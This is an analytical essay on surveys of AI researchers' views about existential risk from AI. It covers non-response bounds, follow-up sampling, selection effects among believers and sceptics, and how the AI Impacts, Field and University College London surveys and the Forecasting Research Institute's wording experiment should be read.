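A funder can also avoid guessing about the people who did not answer by calculating the result twice, first assuming that none of them has the trait in question and then assuming that all of them do. The true figure must lie between these two results, which are called worst-case bounds.

Karnofsky's account mentions a "couple" of highly sceptical researchers among the 25 people his staff met. If that means two, they made up 8% of the group. Another ten requests had not led to a conversation. The share among all 35 people could therefore range from 6% (2 of 35), if none of those ten was highly sceptical, to 34% (12 of 35), if all of them were.

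The distance between the bounds equals the share of people missing, which here is 10 ÷ 35, or about 29 percentage points. The method therefore works badly for surveys that most people ignore. If one person in five answers, the bounds are 80 points apart.

Both extremes are unlikely here, given the few suspected sceptics who declined. If three of the ten missing people were highly sceptical, the share among all 35 would be 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. According to *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of non-response to the 1980 US General Social Survey, ignoring the people who did not answer causes a serious error only if there are many of them and they differ greatly from those who did. In this example, 29% of the people are missing and their rate of strong scepticism is 22 points higher (30% against 8%). The error is therefore about 6 points (29% × 22), which is the difference between 8% and 14%.

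None of these figures describes AI researchers in general. The staff searched for sceptics, which should have raised their share. The staff were also generally within a couple of degrees of separation of the leading researchers they approached, which may have lowered the share if people close to their networks were friendlier to their views. The staff decided who counted as highly sceptical, and the bounds don't account for mistakes in that judgement.

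### Going back to the people who did not answer

Karnofsky hoped to hold many more conversations in the following months. Talking to new people would have told him more about the field, but it would not have shown what the ten he had missed thought. Survey statisticians have a method for learning about people who don't respond. Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprint of work from 1946, proposed drawing a random sample of the people who had not returned a mailed questionnaire and making a much greater effort to reach them. Because the sample is random, its answers can stand in for those of all the non-responders.

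Surveys still use this method. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes an intensive and sometimes more tailored follow-up of the selected people. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample to manage the rising cost of chasing people who do not respond.

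Some people will ignore the second attempt too. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case bounds to the outcomes still missing after the follow-up. In one of the paper's experiments, 536 of 1,980 participants did not report an outcome. Following up with 100 of them narrowed the bounds from 3.25 points wide to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6.

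The same approach could have worked on the ten missing conversations. Suppose the staff had picked five of the ten people at random and offered each a ten-minute call with someone they already trusted, and four had agreed, one of whom was highly sceptical. Depending on the fifth person, one or two of the five would be highly sceptical, which suggests two to four of the original ten. Adding the two sceptics already found would give four to six out of 35, narrowing the range from 6–34% to 11–17%.

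The new range doesn't account for chance in who is selected, which matters a lot with so few people. Even if five of the ten were highly sceptical, a random five would include at most one of them about 10% of the time. The selection must also be random, because if staff went back to the most approachable people, the results might not apply to the others. The method also helps little with people who refuse on principle. They will probably refuse again, though they might answer a single written question about why.

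### Deferring to experts who have not studied the question

Even a funder who reached everyone would have to decide how much weight to give researchers who doubt AI risk but have not studied it. One view is that the funder should largely defer to them, because expertise includes a trained sense of which ideas deserve attention, and a clever argument can more easily mislead a funder without technical knowledge. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that many machine learning researchers put little trust in abstract arguments that lack direct empirical support. If so, a researcher may not read the case for AI risk because they have already judged that kind of argument unreliable.

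By 2016, Karnofsky had reached the opposing view that there may be nobody to defer to. An expert on image recognition knows a great deal about training neural networks, but that knowledge is not enough to determine whether companies will deploy unsafe agents under competitive pressure.

This dispute depends largely on how well experts' first impressions separate good ideas from bad ones. Suppose researchers immediately dismiss 95% of the strange ideas that are wrong and 80% of those that are right. A dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2, in favour of the idea being wrong, which is very weak evidence. If the same researchers studied each idea for a month and then rejected 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, the ratio would be 3. People who favour deference think the ratio for first impressions is closer to 3.

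### Garfinkel's complaint

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Ben Garfinkel took a position between these two views of deference. Garfinkel, who later became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that many AI researchers, perhaps most, "bounce off" at least the shortened versions of the arguments for AI risk, and that his audience should take this seriously. He also complained that many people had been dismissive, but very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with the classic arguments and written down, point by point, where they thought the mistakes were.

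The classic arguments Garfinkel had in mind were mainly those in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. In their standard scenario, a single system leaps far ahead of all others, receives a simple goal and pursues it disastrously. He doubted that such a leap was likely. He also pointed out that machine learning developers tend to direct a system's behaviour through feedback while it becomes more capable, rather than giving it a goal afterwards. Systems trained this way had already learned tasks that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so he did not see why human preferences should be impossible to learn.

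Garfinkel stressed that he was not a technical researcher, but Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) concluded in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that he had probably examined those arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. He said in the interview that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold, though he found the change hard to quantify. He still supported expanding the field of AI safety. He compared his objections to finding gaps in a mathematical proof, which would not show that the theorem was false.

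He had also received little reply to his own criticisms. One person told him he was giving too little weight to arguments for AI risk that nobody had written up properly. Believers and sceptics can both have hidden arguments, and a funder should be equally cautious about giving either side's arguments much credit before seeing them.

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a forum reply to the talk, put the complaint more bluntly: "We have no good critics." It suggested that many critics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, find the arguments so obviously wrong that they do not think it worth their time to do more than say so. This is a weak form of the hidden-counterargument hypothesis, because an argument can seem obviously wrong to someone who cannot say exactly where it fails.

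A commenter on the same post pointed out that a lack of informed criticism is strong evidence for a claim like 2 + 2 = 4, which so many people use that someone would have noticed a mistake, but weak evidence for a claim that few people know or care about. In the earlier formula, k and p are both small for an obscure claim, so a funder should expect silence whether or not the claim is true. The lack of critics was therefore a reason to trust the classic arguments less than arguments that had survived close examination, but not a reason to think them false. Thorstad and Grace have since published detailed criticism, so Garfinkel's description is less accurate now than it was in 2018.

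### Advocates select themselves too

Garfinkel's audience could have replied that the people who had studied the arguments most closely mostly believed them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes an essay in which Philip Trammell explains why this is weak support for the arguments. People who hear an unusual claim listen to a first round of arguments, and those who are not convinced usually leave, so only those who found the first round persuasive hear the second, and so on.

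Suppose a case has ten steps, 80% of listeners accept each step, and people leave at the first step they reject. Of 1,000 people who start, about 134 hear the tenth step (1,000 × 0.8^9) and about 107 accept it. So 80% of those who heard the whole case believe it. If all 1,000 had heard all ten steps, the same 107 people, or 11%, would have accepted every step. Each sceptic would also look mistaken to the believers, because 80% of the people who considered the step that sceptic rejected had accepted it.

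The commenter Raemon replied that the quality of criticism matters too. Over about four years, Raemon had read responses from critics, including Robin Hanson, and became more worried about AI risk because the responses did not seem to address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the selection was so strong that it limited how much a reader could learn from arguments. Another exchange quoted in the comments suggests that an off-putting early step in an argument can protect the later steps from criticism, because the people most likely to find fault with them have already left.

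Stefan Schubert observed on the forum LessWrong that people who expect AI to have smaller effects, whether good or bad, generally take less part in the debate, which tends to make them less visible. Surveys of specialists have the same problem. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* cites a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI topics at places such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. In it, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems failing to do what people intended would drastically reduce the value of the future. A commenter compared citing this survey to polling philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God.

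Neither the believers who stayed nor the sceptics who left fairly represent what researchers would think if they all heard the whole case. A funder could get a fairer sample by choosing researchers at random, before knowing their views, and paying them to read the whole case.

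## Surveys of how much researchers have thought about AI risk

Karnofsky's impression that most AI researchers had spent little time on AI risk came from 25 conversations with people his staff had approached. Two later surveys of larger groups help check this impression. AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers how much they had thought about machines smarter than humans, and Severin Field, then on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, asked 111 people how well they knew the field's main ideas. Most respondents had not studied the question closely, though few had ignored it altogether. It is much less clear that lack of study explains why some are unworried.

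### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, the organisers tried to invite everyone who had published the year before in six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), so they did not have to judge who counted as an expert. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that they found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to opt in or out because of their views about risk. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%, and 2,650 reached the end. The other 85% may think differently, but the survey reached far more people than a funder could talk to.

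In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in response to one of three randomly assigned wordings. The median answer was 5% for future AI advances in general, 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 10% for humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the 10% figure is odd and suggests that wording affects the answers. The means were much higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

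Almost all respondents also answered a question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. About 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

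### How much thought respondents reported

The organisers also asked how much thought respondents had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". They offered five answers, each with an example. They report that 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer. The only other figures they give are combined counts of 621 people for the bottom two answers and 1,113 for the top two. If everyone who finished the survey answered this question, the shares were roughly as follows.

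| Answer | Example given to respondents | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this" | 23%, together with "a little" |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" | 23%, together with "very little" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" | 35% |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" | 32% |
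| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" | 10% |

On these figures, about 58% of respondents had not thought enough to have their own views, which supports a moderate form of Karnofsky's claim. The typical researcher in 2023 had read about the subject occasionally but had not really engaged with it.

Even the 42% who chose one of the top two answers had not necessarily engaged with AI risk. The social impacts of smarter-than-human machines include unemployment, medical progress and the concentration of wealth, so someone could have thought about them for years without considering whether humans might lose control. Respondents also rated their own thinking, and a researcher who has argued about the subject over lunch might claim to have their own views as readily as one who has read *Superintelligence*. Someone who has engaged with the arguments would probably choose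 one of the top two answers, so 42% is better read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who have done so than as an estimate.

*FAQ* (Grace 2025), a defence of the survey's methods, uses the 10.3% figure to argue that people who work on AI safety made up at most about a tenth of the sample, since they would almost certainly call the subject a particular interest. The figure supports AI Impacts' case that enthusiasts did not dominate its survey, but it also gives funders less reason to think that the answers reflect long study.

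The 2023 shares may well understate how much researchers have thought about the question by now. The survey took place in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and researchers have had three eventful years since then to consider it. In October 2025 Grace wrote that results from the 2024 edition were "coming soon".

### What people who had thought little believed

Grace reports that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as the whole sample. This is some evidence against the hidden-counterargument hypothesis. If these researchers had privately dismissed AI risk, most of them should have given answers near zero.

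But their estimate is weak evidence that the risk is real. A person who cannot remember thinking about a subject has little to base a number on, and 5% may just mean that they thought the risk was unlikely but weren't sure. A funder can reasonably conclude that researchers who had not studied AI risk were unsure about it, rather than confident that there was nothing to worry about.

Respondents' reactions to a specific argument support this reading. AI Impacts showed about 1,300 of them Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, including his claim that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Only 14% said the argument did not point at an important problem, while 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. If most researchers had a ready rebuttal, more of them would presumably have rejected the argument.

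Yet only 31% thought working on this problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Many researchers therefore accepted that the problem was important but did not agree that it deserved priority. Some may have expected ordinary engineering to solve it, as some of the people Dewey met did, or thought there was plenty of time. Researchers can be sceptical for these reasons without finding a flaw in Russell's argument, so a funder who asked them only to refute it would miss these reasons.

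### What people who had thought more believed

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median probability for extinction or a similar outcome, 9% rather than 5%. The journal article and an earlier preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), also contain a table with a much larger contrast on the question about the long-run effects of advanced machines. In that table, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less.

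The 71% figure is very unlikely to be right. Another table in the same paper gives the median for extremely bad outcomes as 5% among those who had thought more. If 71% of a group give answers above 10%, the group's median must be above 10% too. The figures also do not fit the survey's overall result:

- 71% of 1,113 people is about 790, and 34% of 621 people is about 211, which makes roughly 1,000 people above 10%.
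- Across the whole survey, 38% of 2,704 people gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, which is about 1,030 people.
- That leaves about 30 such people among the 970 or so remaining respondents, or 3%.

It is hard to believe that people who had thought a moderate amount were so much less worried than both the other groups.

The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict. In the dramatic table, 41% of people who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought less. In the table of medians, those who had thought more were the more hopeful group, with a median of 15% compared with 10%. Swapping the two column headings in the dramatic table would resolve this conflict but not the one over bad outcomes, so swapped headings cannot be the whole explanation.

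If the headings were swapped, the counts of 621 and 1,113 would probably have to be swapped too. About 42% of respondents would then have thought little or very little about the subject, and 23% would have thought a lot or more. The share without views of their own would rise from 58% to 77%, so Karnofsky's claim holds in its moderate form either way. The survey's anonymised responses are public, so anyone could settle the matter by recounting them.

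The modest difference between 9% and 5% is a safer guide. About half of the people who had thought a lot about the subject, or between 300 and 550 researchers depending on which count is right, put the chance of extinction or similar at 9% or less. Not all of them are sceptics, since someone who expects a 5% chance of human extinction has good reason to be worried. But a funder in 2023 who wanted a critic with considered views had more candidates than you would expect from the complaint "We have no good critics", though most of them had not published their views.

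The higher median does not show that thinking about AI risk makes people more worried. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but people may think about it a lot because they are already concerned. Trammell's point about people who leave after finding the first arguments unconvincing also applies. A researcher who looked into AI risk for a week and found it silly might truthfully answer "a little", and would then count as someone who had not thought about it much.

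### Familiarity with the ideas of AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure knowledge more directly. Field sent 1,090 emails, mostly to people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Others went to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the work. Of the 111 people who replied, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked in AI safety.

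Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. Four of the terms came from AI safety: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

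| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract mistakenly states that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The table shows that 21% knew the idea well or a fair amount, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, plus those in the 63% who chose "heard of it". Even so, most of these researchers knew almost nothing about instrumental convergence, at least by that name, although it is a central step in the usual argument for AI risk.

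People can use an idea without recognising its textbook name, so not knowing the name is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Field also asked about four terms from machine learning, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard term for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Many machine learning researchers do this routinely. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems, although most did not know the term for an argument that predicts this. Their agreement does not show that they had worked through the argument, but it does show that they were not closed to it.

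### The tool view and the agent view

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Field identifies two clusters of belief in the answers. The first is that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent, that advanced systems will develop drives of their own, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

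The first cluster is close to Karnofsky's 2012 tool argument. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives. This suggests that the tool idea comes naturally to many researchers, as it did to Karnofsky's technical friends. It does not prove that he was right in 2012 about why experts were silent, because agreeing with a sentence on a questionnaire takes much less thought than raising the objection unprompted.

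The clusters describe which answers tended to go together, but they do not divide respondents neatly into two camps. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they take the risk seriously but think its loudest advocates exaggerate. A funder who sorted researchers into believers and sceptics would have trouble placing such a person, who might be a very useful critic.

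### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned, and suggested that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This adds to the non-engagement hypothesis the claim that sceptics would worry more if they read more, for which there is little evidence.

Familiarity with safety terms is only weakly related to beliefs about AI. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship between two sets of answers, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The strongest correlation Field reports between familiarity with a safety term and one of the main tool or agent beliefs is −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people can always turn AI off. Squaring this gives 0.09, so differences in familiarity account for about 9% of the variation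 in that belief. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the broadest of the terms, had almost no relationship with any of these beliefs. Familiarity with each of the three safety terms Field tested also had little relationship with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09.

The differences are also based on few people. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. About 26 of the 111 people in the sample were familiar with it, and about four of those agreed. The familiar group probably included most of the ten or so AI safety researchers, who disagreed very strongly with the statement on average. If all ten were in the group and none agreed, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 25%. Part of the apparent effect of knowledge may therefore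 come from including AI safety researchers, many of whom were recruited through a fellowship in the subject.

Scepticism could also cause researchers' unfamiliarity with AI safety. A researcher who thinks AI risk is far-fetched has little reason to read about scalable oversight, and teaching them the vocabulary might not change their mind. Field had respondents read short texts about AI, and their views barely changed, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they were sceptical only because they lacked information.

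A third possibility is that some other belief causes both. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Those who doubted this were more likely to think AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and they would also have had less reason to study how to control it. The survey predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, so a survey today might find fewer researchers who are unconcerned for this reason.

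The argument that people are wrong because they are unfamiliar with a subject can also be used against those who worry about AI. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. This correlation, at 0.28, is about as strong as the largest one for the safety terms. A sceptic could use it to argue that people worry about AI because they do not understand the technology, and many researchers would be sympathetic. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, 55% of those who answered a question on the subject thought that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Anyone who thinks a weak correlation with vocabulary does not discredit the worriers has the same reason not to discredit the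 sceptics.

Respondents' own words are a better sign of engagement than the terms they recognise. Field asked what they considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One replied that current language models are "non-agential" and have no motivations or objectives of their own. This objects to a particular step in the argument, and a defender can answer it, for instance by pointing out that companies now build such models into agents. Another said the misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. That reply rejects a version of the argument that its serious proponents do not make, much as the contributors to Edge.org did a decade earlier.

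## Surveys of what researchers worry about, and who answers them

A researcher may know the case for AI risk and stay out of the debate because other problems seem more pressing. A funder who asks only about extinction is unlikely to discover this. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

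### The London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) drew their sample for *What are AI researchers worried about?* from a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They identified 165,226 authors from papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 of those authors, chosen at random. They ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about three-quarters of them from people at universities or other research organisations.

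Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The table gives the four most common worries and the five categories closest to AI risk.

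| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% figure probably understates how many people had AI risk in mind. The disempowerment category, for example, includes an answer about humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable and general, which is close to the definition of AI risk. But even if every answer in the last five categories concerned AI risk and no answer fell into more than one, the total would be only 12%.

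No other worry came close to a majority among researchers either. Existential risk was about a third as common as the most common worry.

The survey also found that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while only 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% includes people who think the risks are as large as the benefits, so it does not show that most researchers think the risks are small. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

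### Why a top worry can differ from a probability

AI Impacts' median estimates of 5% to 10% for extinction or a similar outcome are compatible with the London result because the two surveys asked different things. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which they expect to get worse and may already see every day. How much people worry about a harm depends on how soon they expect it and how easily they can picture it, as well as on how likely and how bad it is.

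AI Impacts found both patterns in a single sample. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, and 86% considered it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals was seventh in the published ranking. Researchers in the two surveys therefore had broadly similar priorities.

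The low ranking does raise doubts about the probabilities. Taken literally, a 5% chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of about 400 million lives, which is hard to rank below misinformation. Perhaps few people rank their worries by expected harm, or perhaps many of those who answered 5% did not firmly believe it. The London survey cannot show which, because it had no question about probabilities.

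It also gives limited insight into why researchers are silent about AI risk. Someone who worries most about jobs may have compared unemployment with extinction, or may never have thought about extinction. A few answers are more revealing. For example, one respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people use much less capable systems, so that person had at least considered a version of AI risk and decided not to worry about it.

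The survey did not define AGI, but 51% of respondents agreed that it is inevitable. Only 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. This makes it less likely that respondents ranked AI risk low only because they thought AGI was impossible, though some may have expected it to take a century.

Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Someone worried about hype might feel that discussing extinction with a funder would add to it. The same person might gladly discuss which of AI's harms most need money, and would then have to say where AI risk ranks among them and why.

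### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys like AI Impacts' treat researchers as experts with special access to the future, which nobody has. They also argue that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and the variety of their concerns, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes a related case against basing government decisions on such numbers.

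In an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace agreed that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but gave two reasons to collect them. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and a survey can show whether that is true. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people may be better than those of whichever official is in charge.

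Grace's first reason is convincing. If many researchers give extinction a chance of 5% or more, their field is not united in dismissing AI risk, however poor they are at forecasting. The London team has the stronger argument if a funder wants to use the 5% to calculate how much to spend. But their complaint about other ways of thinking about risk is only partly fair, since AI Impacts asked about eleven concerns and let respondents add their own.

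When asked for the "one thing" that most worries them, a researcher for whom extinction is a close second can give the same answer as one who thinks it absurd. A funder would do better to ask how researchers would divide a fixed budget among several risks. The closest question in the 2023 survey was how much society should prioritise research on reducing AI's risks, and 70% wanted it to have more priority. But the question covered all potential risks from AI, so some of this support may have come from people worried about bias or misinformation.

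### Three response rates for one survey

Grace put the response rate at 4% for the London survey and 15% for the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey. Both London figures are correct, but they are based on different groups of people.

| Stage | London, 2024: number | Share of 99,516 invited | AI Impacts, 2023: number | Share of 18,459 contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
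| Started (for AI Impacts, answered at least one question) | 7,595 | 7.6% | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3% | 2,650 | 14.4% |
| Used in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% | 2,778 | 15.0% |

Grace compared the London survey's strictest count of responses with AI Impacts' most generous one. The fairest comparison counts only people who finished, which gives 5.3% for the London survey and 14.4% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts probably did better in part because it paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, while the London team sent two.

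Grace also criticised the London team for excluding 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed responses from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. If the excluded respondents had not consented, the team was ethically required to drop their responses.

She also complained that the London team had not been open about how they chose whom to survey. The March 2026 paper, which came out after her reply, describes the selection in detail. It does not answer her more important objection, that the team had not reported any attempt to measure whether the people who answered differed from those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but they do not estimate how unrepresentative they are.

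The two samples also represent different groups. AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, while the London sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The AI Impacts sample would be more useful to a funder looking for technical objections to AI risk, and the London sample to one interested in opinion across a wider research community.

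### How far non-response could change the results

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance. Only 15% of the people contacted responded, so worst-case bounds on this figure are too wide to be of much use. The share among everyone contacted would be 9% (15% × 58%) if no nonrespondents agreed, and 94% if all of them did. By the same calculation, the share naming existential risk in the London survey could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

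Non-response could have turned a large minority into a small majority, but it is unlikely to have made a rare opinion look common. If the true share giving at least 5% was 50% rather than 58%, then 17% of this more worried group would have responded, compared with 13% of the others, a gap that could easily arise. If the true share was only 20%, the response rates would have been 43% and 8%.

One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Another said that cutting a figure from 40% to 20% would be a significant revision. But since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, this commenter thought it implausible that worried researchers were two or three times as likely to respond.

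Grace gives further reasons for thinking the bias small:

- Few people left because of what they saw. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction.
- Recognising the organisers probably made little difference. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's, and each had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.
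- Some known biases run the other way. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

Women were also less likely to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. The strongest evidence for Grace's position is still that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. They had no obvious reason to take part out of fear of extinction.

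Some people may still have declined because they object to the survey, as Dietterich did. Grace knows of a few such cases and says a tiny informal poll suggested that they could be something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. If they were, and all of them would have put the chance of an extinction-level outcome below 5% while the other non-respondents resembled respondents, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%.

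In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part in its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands contacted did so. Two of them cited, among other reasons, consequences they feared from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI progress and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". If one in six non-respondents stayed away for reasons like these, the 58% would fall to just under 50% on the same assumptions. Twelve volunteers cannot establish that rate, but the two who objected are direct evidence that some researchers refuse on principle.

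Critics who don't answer a survey may be a small part of the field and barely affect the median, so the survey can still give a fairly accurate picture of average opinion. But they may include some of the people with the most developed objections, whom a funder most wants to hear. A funder should therefore worry more about missing them than about an error of a few percentage points.

### When examples changed the answers

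A higher response rate would not help if the number people give depends mainly on how the survey asks for it. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published the most dramatic evidence of this effect in 2023, as part of a larger project on catastrophic risks. The project's main component was a tournament for experts and accurate forecasters, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

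In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers later showed people from this sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

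The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that when the team tried again with a list that left out the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest probability on it. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" rather than a particular number. Others may say 5% for the same reason when asked for a percentage. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

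The experiment also does not show which change mattered more, because it added examples and replaced percentages with odds at the same time. Researchers could separate the effects by randomly giving each AI expert one of four versions of the question, using either percentages or odds, with or without examples. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the new wording on experts.

Grace doubts that the effect explains her survey's results. She argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is weak, because the college graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause before their answers fell to 1 in 15 million, and many of them probably had no settled belief to round.

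Her other arguments are better. She notes that the result comes from a single experiment, and that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI gave somewhat higher estimates, although the experiment might suggest they would give lower ones. An institute staff member, commenting on its announcement, also expected the tournament's experts to be less affected than the public because most already had considered views. That reason applies less to AI Impacts' respondents, most of whom had not thought enough about the subject to have views of their own.

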